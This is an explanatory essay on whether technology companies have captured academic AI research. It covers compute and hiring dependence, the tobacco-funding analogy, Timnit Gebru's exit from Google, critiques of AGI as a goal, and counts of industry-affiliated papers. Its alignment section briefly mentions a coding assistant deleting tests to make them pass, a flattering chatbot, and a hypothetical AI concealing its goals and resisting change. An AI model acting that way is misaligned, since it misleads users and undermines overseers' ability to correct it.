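# Has industry captured academic AI research? AGI timelines, alignment and the measurement of company influence on papers

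## Background: companies, universities and AI papers

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) work in universities, in companies, and often in both. Over about the past fifteen years, companies have come to own most of the computers and large models the field uses, and they hire most of its new PhDs. Critics argue that this gives a handful of technology firms influence over what university researchers study and believe. In particular, they say it has spread the ideas that AI as capable as people is near and that the main problem is making such AI pursue the right goals. These critics allege academic capture, in which outside interests rather than scholarly judgement determine what a field studies, concludes or treats as credible.

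### How AI research is published

Careers in machine learning depend mainly on conference papers, whereas careers in most sciences depend on journal articles. The best-known general conferences are NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Researchers who work on language also aim to publish at ACL, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

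The big conferences all review papers in much the same way. Authors submit a paper of eight to ten pages without their names on it. Three or more reviewers score it for novelty, soundness and clarity. Reviewers include company employees as well as academics. Most are unpaid, and many have their own papers under review at the same conference. The authors reply to the reviews, and a more senior researcher weighs them and recommends a decision. Somewhere between a fifth and a third of submissions are accepted. Reviewers rarely rerun an experiment, and they couldn't if only one company can afford to train the model.

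Most authors post their paper on arXiv before it is reviewed. arXiv is a free server for preprints (papers that have not yet gone through review), where moderators check that a submission is on topic and looks like research but do not referee it. Posting takes days and review takes months, so a preprint can gather hundreds of citations before any reviewer has reported. Preprints also weaken the anonymity of review, since a reviewer who has already seen the preprint of a Google paper knows where it came from. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), lists about 124,000 AI publications in journals for 2024, 62,500 on preprint servers and 62,000 at conferences. Some of those preprints will later be accepted and counted as journal or conference publications.

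Companies also publish on their own sites. A firm that releases a large model usually posts a technical report or a "system card", a document on what the model can do and what risks the firm found. The firm may invite outside testers, but it decides what to include, and no editor can reject the document. Academics cite it in the same reference lists and format as refereed papers. Companies also disclose less in these reports than they used to. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, training data or training time of several of their largest systems, according to Stanford HAI, and developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

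### AGI, timelines and alignment

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but there is no agreed test for it. Some writers require a system that can do any job a person does at a computer, others include physical work, and others require the system to cost less than the person. A forecaster can give dates decades apart for these definitions without changing their view of the technology.

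A timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or something close to it, will arrive. People usually state it as the year by which they think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. Somebody with a timeline of 2040 may well also see a 10% chance of AGI before 2030. That 10% chance can matter more for policy than the 2040 date, which is one reason a single year is a poor summary of what a person believes.

Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. Much of it deals with mundane failures, such as a coding assistant that deletes tests when a programmer tells it to make them pass, or a chatbot that flatters its users when it should correct them. Alignment also includes work on a more distant worry, that an AI more capable than people might conceal its goals and resist attempts to change them. The two kinds of work share some techniques and researchers. But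 a researcher can spend a whole career on problems like the coding assistant's without expecting AGI at all, so the number of alignment papers doesn't measure how many researchers believe in short timelines.

### What universities need from companies

Most discussions of dependence start with figures that Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson published in *Science* in 2023. They argue that industry increasingly dominates three ingredients of modern AI research, which MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* lists as computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI*, a longer account from the same MIT group, gives most of the numbers, which cover the field up to about 2022, before the present generation of models.

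A company with users gets data as a by-product of its service. WhatsApp alone carried roughly 100 billion messages a day in 2020.

Ahmed and his co-authors found that industry's image-recognition models in 2021 were on average 29 times larger than academic ones. They measured size by the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training, as a stand-in for computing power, which nobody records consistently. All the models came from one benchmark, ImageNet. The figure is therefore a rough indication of the gap in one part of the field, and nobody can repeat the calculation for today's largest models because their makers don't disclose parameter counts. Canadian data show the shortage more directly. Academic demand for graphics processors (the chips that do most AI training) on the national research platform rose 25-fold after 2013, and in recent years the platform could meet only about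 20% of it.

US federal agencies outside defence put about $1.5 billion into AI in 2021, and the European Union planned to spend $1.2 billion. Google had already spent roughly $1.5 billion on a single laboratory, DeepMind, in 2019. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023), an analysis of company research, describes computing as becoming too expensive for academic labs to afford alone, and ownership has grown more concentrated since. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A professor who wants to run a large experiment often has to rent computing from one of these firms or ask it for credits.

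Brookings reports that companies hired 21% of new AI PhDs in North America in 2004 and nearly 70% in 2020, while the share in the life sciences was between 30% and 40% over the same years. Companies also hired eight times as many AI professors from US computer science departments as they had in 2006.

According to Stanford HAI, which uses the same association's survey of departments in the United States and Canada, the number of new AI PhDs going to companies barely rose, from 280 in 2022 to 288 in 2024, while the number taking university jobs rose from 79 to 145. Among graduates who went to a company, a university or a government, the companies' share fell from 77% to 65%. The 70% figure is therefore out of date as evidence of a rising trend, but 65% is still a large share. A doctoral student who expects to apply to Google also has a reason to work on what Google likes, whether or not she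 ends up there.

Finally, researchers depend on companies for the models themselves. Developers offered access to 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through an API, which lets outsiders send requests to a model and receive its answers. Researchers can test such a model but cannot inspect its internal workings, and the company can change or retire it during a study. Models with downloadable weights reduce the problem, but companies also make most of the strong ones.

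Universities also benefit from industry's role in AI. PyTorch and TensorFlow, the software libraries in which academics write most of their experiments, came out of Meta and Google, and Thompson told Eastwood, in *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, that industry's being better at AI research "isn't something to vilify". He worried instead that AI lacks a division of labour between universities and companies. In pharmaceuticals, universities can look for new drug targets at a reasonable cost while companies pay for the clinical trials. In AI, basic and applied research are harder to separate. The transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, was basic research when researchers at Google Brain invented it in 2017, and it went into products almost at once. Whoever dominates applied research therefore also influences basic research.

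### Who builds the notable models

The most commonly quoted outcome is the share of important AI systems that companies build. In the 2023 figures, industry's share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. The usual source for current numbers is the database behind Epoch AI's *AI Models*, which covers more than 3,500 systems since 1950 and flags some as notable. Stanford HAI used a February 2026 copy of that database and counted 95 notable models for 2025. Companies built 87 of them (92%), universities and companies together built five, and universities alone built one.

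What this number shows depends on how "notable" and "industry" are defined. A model is notable if it met any one of five criteria: it improved on the state of the art, drew many citations, had over a million monthly users, mattered historically, or cost over a million dollars to train. At least two of these are within reach of companies but mostly not of university departments. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication*, which republishes the database and was last updated on 26 November 2026, explains that a model counts as a collaboration only when at least 30% of its authors come from each side. A team with one university author in five would presumably be counted as industry. The count for 2026 is still incomplete, and Epoch AI warns that the list is not exhaustive and relies on what developers make public.

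The 92% is a fair measure of who builds the most widely discussed AI systems, but a bad measure of who does AI research. Among 2024 publications whose authors' employers Stanford HAI could identify, universities accounted for 68% and companies for 11%. The 92% and the publication shares are both correct, and people on opposite sides of the argument tend to cite different ones.

### Capture and conflict of interest

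Economists first applied the idea of capture to regulators. George Stigler argued in 1971 that an industry tends to acquire the regulation that governs it and shape it for its own benefit. This can happen without bribery. Firms have a great deal at stake and monitor every rule closely, while each member of the public has too little at stake to do so. Officials get their information from the firms, and some hope to work for them one day.

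The word still has this sense in AI policy. University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* defines corporate capture as a process by which regulation and public bodies come to serve corporations rather than people. The researchers read 100 news stories about four AI policy events between 2023 and 2025 and found 249 instances that fitted one of 27 patterns. One of the most common was "narrative capture", their term for attempts to sway officials with a story, such as that regulation stifles innovation. Most of the instances were attempts reported by journalists, and the count doesn't show how many succeeded. One of the researchers says that they cannot draw a causal link from such attempts to citizens' loss of influence.

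Critics of the technology companies have since applied the word "capture" to universities, because academics, like regulators, get data and tools from the firms and may later work for them. But a research field has no legal mandate against which an observer can check its conduct, as a regulator does. Researchers are free to change their minds about what is worth studying, and they may do so because the companies have shown them something true. To say that companies diverted the field, one needs some idea of what it would have studied without them, and nobody can observe that directly.

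A conflict of interest is a relationship that tends to make a researcher's judgement less reliable, whether or not it does so in a particular case. A judge whose sister is the defendant has a conflict of interest even if she rules fairly. Similarly, finding that a professor holds a company grant can establish a conflict, but not that his results are wrong. Conference organisers use the phrase more narrowly, for a reviewer who shares an employer or recent papers with an author.

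### Four claims

People who say that industry has captured AI research usually mean several things at once. Separating them helps because each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Companies are present in the research, as employers, funders, or suppliers of computing power and data. One tests this by counting, from author lists and acknowledgements.
2. Their presence changes what researchers study or what they find. This takes a comparison, between papers with and without company ties or between the same people's work before and after.
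3. Academics have adopted the companies' beliefs about AGI and alignment. Surveys can show what academics believe. Showing that they got it from the companies is harder, since the belief may be older than the companies or may have come from the same evidence.
4. Papers make those beliefs look established when nobody has tested them. Here somebody has to read the papers and follow the citations back to whatever first supported the claim.

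Some of the claims could be true and others false. A lecturer can come to believe from a podcast that AGI is imminent, without ever having had a company grant. An author who privately doubts that AGI is imminent can still mention it at the start of a paper because everyone else does.

Or suppose a hospital laboratory trains a model to find fractures in X-rays, using processors that Google lent it. The team had already chosen the question and would have got the same accuracy on rented machines. Its members think AGI is a century away, if it comes at all, and their paper does not mention AGI. A count of company ties should include this paper, but the other three claims are false of it.

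The influence of companies on real papers is usually harder to judge. The MIT project behind the Brookings article lists Microsoft, IBM and Accenture among its funders, but the article warns against the power of large technology firms and makes no forecast about AGI. In those respects, the funding seems to have had no effect. The article also recommends that academics get more cloud computing at public expense, and Microsoft and IBM both sell cloud computing. A reader can't tell from the text whether the grants influenced that advice. To find out, one would have to see what similar researchers recommend when no such company funds them.

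## Five answers to the question of capture

People take five positions in this debate. Some say companies have captured academic AI research because researchers depend on them for money and computing power. Others also say there is capture, but attribute it to a story about AGI that suits the companies. Others deny that any capture has happened. Some agree that outsiders shaped what the field thinks about AGI, but point to charitable foundations and a close community of researchers. And some think academics have made the opposite mistake of disbelieving the companies for too long. A person can consistently hold more than one of these positions.

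### Dependence and the tobacco comparison

In 1954, after studies linked smoking to lung cancer, the American tobacco companies ran full-page advertisements in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with the people who safeguard public health. They also set up a research fund, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, which by 1986 boasted of over $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 papers. Lawyers often chose the projects and refused proposals that acknowledged that nicotine was addictive or smoking dangerous. They liked projects that might attribute lung cancer to something else, such as keeping pet birds. Most of the money went to work that had nothing to do with the health effects of tobacco, and much of that work was good. At a trial in Mississippi in 1990, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that had taken the council's grants.

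In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) ask whether large technology companies get the same things from universities that tobacco companies got from funding research. They take four purposes of research funding from the literature on tobacco and look for a counterpart to each in the technology industry. Their title alludes to Project Whitecoat, in which Philip Morris looked for scientists without known tobacco links who might testify against rules on second-hand smoke.

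| What the money bought | Tobacco companies | Technology companies |
|---|---|---|
| A responsible public image | A research council with distinguished scientific advisers | The Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon helped found in 2016. The human rights group Access Now later left, saying it had seen no change in the companies' attitude |
| Influence over universities and events | Imperial Tobacco stopped sponsoring a law conference at the University of Toronto after law students there helped bring charges over a cigarette sale to a minor | At NeurIPS from 2015 to 2019, all but one of the workshops on ethics had an organiser with a current or recent job at a large technology company |
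| Influence over research questions | Refusal of proposals that treated smoking as dangerous | Grants and awards to professors who work on AI ethics |
| Friendly experts | Money for researchers who would testify against regulation | Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, cited a Google-funded paper to Congress without mentioning the funding |

The argument does not require anyone to be dishonest. Professors have to raise money, and in computer science much of it comes from a few companies. Those companies see an ethical problem as, roughly, one that a technical fix can solve. Applicants learn which proposals succeed and write more of them, so the field drifts towards the companies' view. Abdalla and Abdalla say outright that they cannot prove intent. Historians know what the tobacco companies intended only because litigation forced the release of their internal documents, and no court has forced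 the release of comparable documents about AI research.

For the premise about money, they looked up the tenure-track computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, mostly from CVs and personal websites. Of the 49 who had published on AI ethics since 2015, 19 had at some time won a grant or award from a large technology company, 14 apparently had not, and 16 had posted too little to tell. The headline figure of 58% is 19 out of the 33 whose funding they could establish. Depending on the other 16, the true share among the 49 is between 39% and 71%. Adding doctoral fellowships and any past job, including internships, raises the count to 32 of the 33.

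Of all 83 AI professors in these departments whose funding was known, 48 had direct company funding, which is also 58%. The paper makes little of this comparison. The ethics researchers were about as likely to have company funding as AI professors overall, and there is no sign here that companies singled them out. This doesn't hurt the argument from dependence, which is about ordinary grant-seeking, but it does weaken the parallel with a tobacco fund that sought out particular scientists.

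### Which features carry over

AI does resemble tobacco in some ways. In both industries, companies gave money to outsiders whose independence was valuable to them, and they gave more as public opinion soured. Peer review is no better a safeguard against bias in AI research than it was in medicine, which had peer review throughout the tobacco years. Reviewers judge the papers they are sent and can't see which projects were never proposed. Google itself has treated funding as a reason to suspect bias. When Campaign for Accountability criticised academics who took Google's money, Google answered that the group's own funding came from its rival Oracle.

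The comparison with tobacco is much weaker on concealment. The tobacco companies privately accepted the cancer findings while paying to cast doubt on them. Abdalla and Abdalla mention leaked emails in which Facebook staff discussed Cambridge Analytica's breaches of Facebook's rules, but those concern a product, and nobody has found equivalent evidence about research grants. The harms also differ, since a death from lung cancer is easier to identify than damage to democracy from a recommendation algorithm. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm.

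AI companies also have more mixed motives for funding research than tobacco companies had. Cigarette makers did not need lung research to make cigarettes, but Google uses machine learning papers in its products and hires the students who write them. A Google grant to a professor is therefore weaker evidence of a public relations campaign than a tobacco grant was. AI researchers are worse off in one respect, though, because studying how a company's model behaves requires access that the company can refuse. Epidemiologists could study smokers without asking Philip Morris for anything.

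The largest difference between the tobacco and AI industries is also the one that matters most for AGI. Tobacco companies paid to create doubt about the danger of their product, while the heads of several AI companies say publicly that future AI could be catastrophic. The analogy could still hold if talk of distant dangers draws attention away from present ones, much as tobacco money drew scientists away from studying smoking and into the basic biology of cancer, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. *The Grey Hoodie Project* is about ethics and fairness research and makes no case about AGI.

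Abdalla and Abdalla say openly that they chose the tobacco comparison because early readers could not see how funding might sway research, and the comparison provoked a gut reaction that made them engage. It is effective for that purpose, but it is a poor way to estimate the size of the effect. Their proposals are milder than the comparison. They want researchers to publish all their funding and past affiliations, and people who study the social effects of technology to be financially independent, but they accept company funding for work on many technical problems.

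### Whittaker and the Cold War

Meredith Whittaker ran a research group at Google before she co-founded the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry. In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), she focuses on computing power, whereas Abdalla and Abdalla write mainly about grants. Her argument is roughly as follows.

1. The celebrated advances of the previous decade came mainly from concentrated data and computing power, and not from new scientific ideas.
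2. A handful of companies own the data and the computers.
3. Academics who want to study modern AI must therefore get access from those companies.
4. Whoever grants access can shape what researchers, and through them the public, know about AI and the business behind it.
5. The companies face regulation, so they have a reason to use this power against critics.

She draws a parallel with the US military, which shaped what American universities studied during the Cold War and punished some dissenters. Shah (2025), in *The steep cost of capture*, a blog post named after the article, quotes her as writing that the military's influence encouraged "complacency in the face of overblown claims masked in scientific authority". Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research* lists her modern examples, including company-sponsored PhDs, company offices on campus, and a partnership between the US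 National Science Foundation and Amazon on research into fairness. She also objects to a Stanford centre for "foundation models", a term she regards as a new label for the large language models that critics had already attacked.

In a social media thread, Whittaker says professors can either pay the retail price for computing, which none of them can afford at the largest scale, or get it cheaply or free by taking a second affiliation or a job at a company. She thinks public programmes that buy academics time on company machines make things worse, because the money goes to the same firms and dependence on them becomes normal.

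The third step has some support. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) found that as the gap in computing power grew, academic-only teams became rarer in compute-intensive research, especially on foundation models. The timing fits Whittaker's account but doesn't establish the cause. The argument has also spread to neighbouring fields. *Capital and CHI* (2025) proposes "technological capture", by analogy with regulatory capture, to explain how capital shapes research on human–computer interaction.

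Her first step is too strong. ImageNet, the labelled image collection behind much of the progress after 2012, was an academic project, and the transformer was a new idea as well as a use of computing power. Most of her argument holds without that step, because it only requires that the research now needs resources universities lack. The argument is weaker between the fourth and fifth steps, since a company can have the power and a motive to shape what others know without doing so. Critics usually cite what happened at Google in 2020 as evidence that a company has done so.

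### The departure of Timnit Gebru

In the autumn of 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote a survey of the risks of large language models, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", with the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington and several colleagues. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) describes a draft with four main worries. Training such models uses a lot of energy. They learn from collections of text too big for anyone to check for racism and sexism. Their fluent output can deceive people. Because they make money, they also draw research effort away from approaches that might achieve real understanding or need less data. This last worry amounts to a theory of capture. The subject also mattered to Google's business, since its language model BERT already helped to run its search engine.

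Neither side disputes these basic events. Managers told Gebru that the paper could not go ahead as a Google paper. She replied that she would leave unless Google met certain conditions. Google refused, and her employment ended at once.

Google's account comes from an email that Jeff Dean, its head of research, sent to staff. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints it in full next to one of Gebru's. Dean wrote that the company required two weeks to review a paper and had received this one a day before the deadline. He said that someone then approved and submitted it without waiting for the reviewers, who later found that it fell below Google's standard because it ignored research on making large models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru demanded, among other things, the names of everyone the managers had consulted and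 said she would leave if her demands were not met, and Google accepted her resignation. When reporters asked about the case, the company declined to comment and referred them to this email, according to Fortune (2020).

By Gebru's account, she told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, sent it to more than 30 researchers, and heard nothing of substance from those departments for two months. Then, at a meeting called with a few hours' notice, a senior manager told her to retract the paper within about a week. The objections were in a confidential document that her own manager could read to her but not give her, and nobody would tell her who had written it. She wrote a long reply and got no answer. Gebru says that Google fired her.

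In *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, Simonite (2021) reconstructs the weeks before Gebru left Google. Dean had known about the paper since October and had written that he would learn from reading it. According to Gebru's memory and notes, the confidential document criticised the paper as too bleak and claimed that Google had engineered its own uses of the technology to avoid the problems. Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google explained who had reviewed it and set up a more transparent process. Megan Kacholia, a manager, rejected the offer and also cited an email in which Gebru had told a list of women colleagues that Google's diversity programmes were a waste of effort.

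Dean's scholarly objections look weak in hindsight. The paper had 128 references, and the conference accepted it. A Google researcher in Montreal said that internal reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Simonite notes that a complaint about missing citations normally leads to a revision. Dean may still have been right about the late notice. Simonite also reports explanations that have little to do with censorship, such as a turf war with other ethics teams at Google and managers' fear that Gebru would circulate their feedback. He concludes that it is unclear who decided to stop the paper, or why.

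Other cases make it less likely that this was only a clash of personalities. Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) reports that Google began an extra review of papers on "sensitive topics" that year, and in at least three cases asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. Simonite adds that another Google researcher, Nicholas Carlini, complained that lawyers had softened a later paper on language models and removed its references to Google's technology. The "positive tone" remark came from a senior manager reviewing one study, though Abdalla and Abdalla quote it as a general instruction from public relations staff. Insurance Journal's reprint of the report, *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), includes the manager's next sentence, which said that this did not mean hiding from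 the real challenges.

This shows that companies sometimes interfere with what their employees publish about their products. It affects universities only indirectly, through papers written jointly by university and company researchers and through the conclusions other researchers draw from it. Bender, who had tenure, spoke freely, but she withheld the names of her Google co-authors for fear of reprisals and predicted a chilling effect on AI ethics research. Some academics instead distanced themselves from Google. Luke Stark of the University of Western Ontario turned down a $60,000 grant from the company in protest, and the conference dropped it as a sponsor.

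### AGI as the wrong goal

Google dismissed Gebru's co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, in February 2021, saying she had taken confidential documents. She and fifteen co-authors later wrote the fullest academic case against AGI as an aim, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025). The paper is less about who pays for research than about what researchers think it is for. They argue that a field needs goals specific enough for people to test and argue about, that AGI is not such a goal, and that pursuing it aggravates six problems AI research already has, which they call traps.

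1. Illusion of consensus: because everybody uses the word AGI, it sounds as though everybody wants the same thing. In fact researchers disagree about what it is and how one would recognise it, and those disagreements often reflect different values.
2. Supercharging bad science: a vague goal makes for vague hypotheses. A team builds a system, gets a good score, and then decides what the score was evidence for. The authors also complain that researchers borrow words like "imagination" for a model's behaviour without checking that it resembles the human faculty.
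3. Presuming value-neutrality: definitions of "universal intelligence" look purely mathematical, but any account of intelligence contains a judgement about which abilities are worth having.
4. Goal lottery: luck or incentives can make a goal popular without making it a good one. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by "economically valuable work", which suits a business but is a contentious choice for a science.
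5. Generality debt: calling a system general lets its makers put off saying what it is for. An engineer can test a bridge under its normal load, but nobody can name the normal conditions for a system that supposedly does anything.
6. Normalized exclusion: if one model will do every job, its builders feel less need to ask nurses, psychologists or the people it will affect. The cost of the largest models also shuts out most universities.

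Blili-Hamelin and colleagues propose having more goals, making them more specific, and involving more kinds of people in choosing them. They consider the objection that researchers could simply define AGI better. One group has already proposed levels of AGI resembling the standard levels for self-driving cars, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues grant that such work avoids some of the traps. But they argue that the word now has a cultural appeal that no careful definition will remove. They also argue that people want AGI as a goal because it promises to unify the field, and that unifying the field is a bad idea.

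Only the fourth and sixth traps have much to do with companies. The others could arise in a field where no company had ever hired anyone. The paper argues mostly from examples, and it gives no count to support its assertion that the vast majority of references to AGI repeat claims about it uncritically. It also assumes that AGI steers the field, which other people flatly deny. Two of its authors worked at Google and two at the AI company Hugging Face, and it acknowledges a fairness programme that Amazon helped to fund. These ties complicate the argument about dependence on companies, because working at Google did not, at least in 2025, stop researchers from publicly opposing a goal that Google pursues.

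The AI Now Institute argues that talk of AGI benefits companies and their investors, because the prospect of AGI justifies almost any amount of spending. If AGI is near and more data and computing power will get us there, it makes sense to put more money into the firms that already have the most of both. Governments gain an excuse not to regulate, because they can argue that someone else will build AGI if American companies don't. Schmidt has defended data centres' energy use by arguing that people will not organise themselves to solve climate change, so AI has a better chance of solving it. The institute also argues that workers with first-hand knowledge of a hospital or a school lose their standing as experts to people who know about AI models.

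AI Now's history of the term fits this account. "AGI" first appeared in 1997 as a contrast to expert systems, the narrow, rule-based programs of the time. It attracted little interest until companies such as OpenAI took it up in the 2010s and then made it central to their marketing. AI Now cites press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to define AGI as the point at which OpenAI's systems can generate $100 billion in profit.

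AI Now applies the argument to people who fear AGI as well. It says that warnings of extinction make the systems sound powerful, which attracts investment and encourages an arms race with China. This may be true, but it makes the thesis hard to refute. If a founder who promises a cure for cancer and a critic who predicts human extinction both serve the industry, it is not obvious what anyone could say about AGI that would not serve it.

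Companies can also profit from a belief without having caused it. AI Now identifies a motive for companies to spread the idea that AGI is near, but other evidence would be needed to show that the idea is false, or that academics got it from them. AI Now itself thinks that most researchers did not, and quotes a survey in which 76% of respondents thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

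### The case that nothing was captured

People who deny capture can cite the same survey, in which three quarters of respondents in early 2025 doubted the companies' main route to AGI. If the companies have spent years and billions persuading academics that AGI is near, this result means they are either largely failing to capture academics or not trying to.

Their case starts from the work AI researchers do, such as segmenting tumours in scans, translating between languages with few speakers, and proving bounds on how fast an algorithm converges. This work doesn't require a view about AGI, and they say most of it doesn't express one. One can check part of this by counting how often AGI appears in the titles of NeurIPS papers. Nearly seven in ten of the publications that Stanford HAI could assign to a type of employer came from universities, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the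 field has become a branch of the industry.

They also have an innocent explanation for the companies' large share of citations. Academics cite the transformer paper because they use transformers, and they write experiments in PyTorch because it works. They can use these tools without adopting the companies' opinions about AI, just as a biologist can use a Zeiss microscope without adopting Zeiss's opinions about biology.

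Finally, the worry about advanced AI is older than the firms said to have planted it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves trace the ambition of human-level AI to a 1955 proposal by John McCarthy and others. In 1965, more than thirty years before Google existed, the mathematician I. J. Good wondered how people would keep control of a machine smarter than they were.

Whittaker would probably say that the microscope example proves her point, because Zeiss does not also hire most of the new biologists, own the specimens and publish its own biology. Researchers come to depend on companies because the companies are useful to them, and an academic who has never thought about AGI may still have dropped a project because no company would lend the processors. The survey covered opinions about AGI, not abandoned projects, so it does not rule this out. The idea's age also does not explain why it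 moved from the margins to the centre of public debate when it did. That shift came as the companies were growing, which is awkward for the view that they had no part in it.

### Foundations and a close community

One possible explanation is that academic and company researchers share ideas because they come from the same community, not because of the companies' research budgets. On this view, people who worried about advanced AI gathered around online forums, charities and a few university institutes before there was much money in the subject. Wealthy donors who shared the worry then paid for fellowships, research groups and workshops. People took their ideas with them as they moved between the charities, the universities and the new AI companies. A professor and a company researcher may therefore agree only because they read the same essays ten years earlier. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues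 studied this community in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024).

If this is right, counts of company ties may miss relevant funding. Abdalla and Abdalla's count covers grants from fourteen named companies. It would leave out a grant from Schmidt's private foundation, although Abdalla and Abdalla report that Schmidt took advice on which AI ethicists the foundation should fund. Such money comes from a technology fortune but not from a technology company, and it is debatable which of the two matters.

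The explanation also applies to critics of the industry. After leaving Google, Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute for research free of the big companies' influence. According to Biometric Update, it started with $3.7 million from the MacArthur, Ford, Kapor, Open Society and Rockefeller foundations. She said that if one funder took offence at the institute's findings, she would find another. That plan is reasonable, and it works for her because there are several foundations with different views. Whether the people worried about AGI have had a similar choice of donors depends on who funded them. Even if they had only one, that donor might have paid them for work they already wanted to do.

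### The charge that academics were too slow

The remaining answer is that the field's real bias was towards doubt, because a professor risks more by making a wild prediction than by dismissing one. People who hold this view say that AI has progressed faster than most academics expected, and that company researchers saw this first because they had the computers to run the experiments and unreleased models to try. They believe that academics who now take AGI more seriously are catching up with the evidence rather than giving in to industry influence.

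AI research has made this kind of mistake before. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe how the field neglected deep learning for decades, partly because of gatekeeping against unpopular research, while industry put its money into expert systems. They use this history to warn against letting one goal crowd out the rest, but it is equally a reason to doubt the judgement of academic gatekeepers. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, the Stochastic Parrots draft called the effort going into large language models misdirected. The criticism was scientific and social, so commercial success does not prove it wrong, but a department that acted on it would have missed the main technical development of the period.

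Some of the sceptics' evidence has also dated quickly. AI Now named FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of hard mathematics problems, as one of the tests too narrow to reveal much about AGI, because they consist of clear questions with definite answers. Later models have improved several-fold on its hardest tier. Higher scores don't remove AI Now's objection, but anyone who took the early low scores as a sign that AGI was far off would soon have had to reconsider.

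Enthusiasts have also made bad forecasts. AI Now recalls that the Reagan administration spent about a billion dollars in the 1980s on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which was meant to bring broad advances in machine intelligence and failed to meet its own goals. A sceptic who said in 1985 that the government was wasting its money would have been right. Records of past forecasts can show which side has been wrong more often lately, but they can't by themselves show why people believed what they did. If a company researcher with stock options predicted fast progress and turns out to be right, she may have made the prediction because she had seen research results or because it was good for the stock.

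This position is also compatible with the first two. Academics could have been both wrong about the speed of progress and dependent on companies for the means to study it, which would have made it hard for them to correct the error on their own.

### The five factual disputes

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as whether a science should have one overarching goal. Much of the rest depends on five questions of fact.

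1. How many papers have company ties? People who allege dependence tend to count grants, borrowed computers and past jobs, while those who deny capture prefer to count authors' current employers. They can get very different numbers from the same papers.
2. Do the ties change the research? Abdalla and Abdalla expect company money to alter which questions people ask, even where every answer is honest. Their opponents expect much the same work with or without it.
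3. Where do AGI forecasts come from? AI Now stresses what companies gain from short timelines. Others attribute them to a community that held such views early, or to the evidence of fast progress.
4. Who set the alignment research agenda? Companies, foundations and university researchers are all candidates, and so are writers who belonged to none of these. The order in which they took up the problems is a matter of record, at least in part.
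5. Do papers lend authority to speculative claims, such as that AGI is near, by citing others who merely assumed the same? The people who deny capture think this happens too seldom to matter, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think it is the normal case.

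## How many papers have company ties

Estimates of the share of AI papers with company ties range from about a tenth, as in Stanford HAI's 11% for 2024, to about four fifths. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues found company ties in 79% of the highly cited papers from 2018 and 2019 that they read for *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022). Both numbers can be right, because the result depends on which papers are counted, which organisations are considered companies, how many company authors make a paper industrial, and whether funding and past jobs matter as well as current employers. Several of these choices can roughly double the result.

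### Counting authors' employers

The simplest method is the affiliation count, which uses the employers listed under the authors' names. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) applied it to natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language, in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*.

1. They downloaded 66,924 papers published since 2000 from the ACL Anthology, the free archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics.
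2. They converted the PDFs to structured text with software and extracted each author's affiliation, along with the year and the venue.
3. They dropped 8,237 items, including files that would not convert, papers with missing or garbled affiliations, whole volumes of proceedings, and anything with more than 100 authors or references. That left 58,687 papers.
4. They sorted the affiliations by searching for telltale words. "GmbH", "Ltd" or "Uber" indicated a company, and "University" did not. They inspected the results and revised the word lists several times.
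5. They called a paper industrial if at least one author had a company affiliation.

By this rule, 27.65% of the papers were industrial. The yearly share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. Over the whole period, the industrial share was 35% at EMNLP (Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing, one of the field's largest conferences), 32% at ACL and 18% at workshops.

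Sorting affiliations by words might count the Federal University of Amazonas as a company because its name contains "Amazon", and might miss a start-up with an unfamiliar name. Bosten and Kleinberg could place 99.62% of affiliations in some category, but that figure measures coverage, not accuracy. They have published their data and code, so a sceptic can check the labels by hand on a sample of a few hundred papers.

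The last step affects the result more. Just 1,574 papers, or 2.68%, had only company authors, so about nine in ten of the "industrial" papers also had an author from outside industry. Critics can cite this as evidence of how far companies reach into university research, while people who doubt that companies dominate can reply that academics helped write nearly all the papers.

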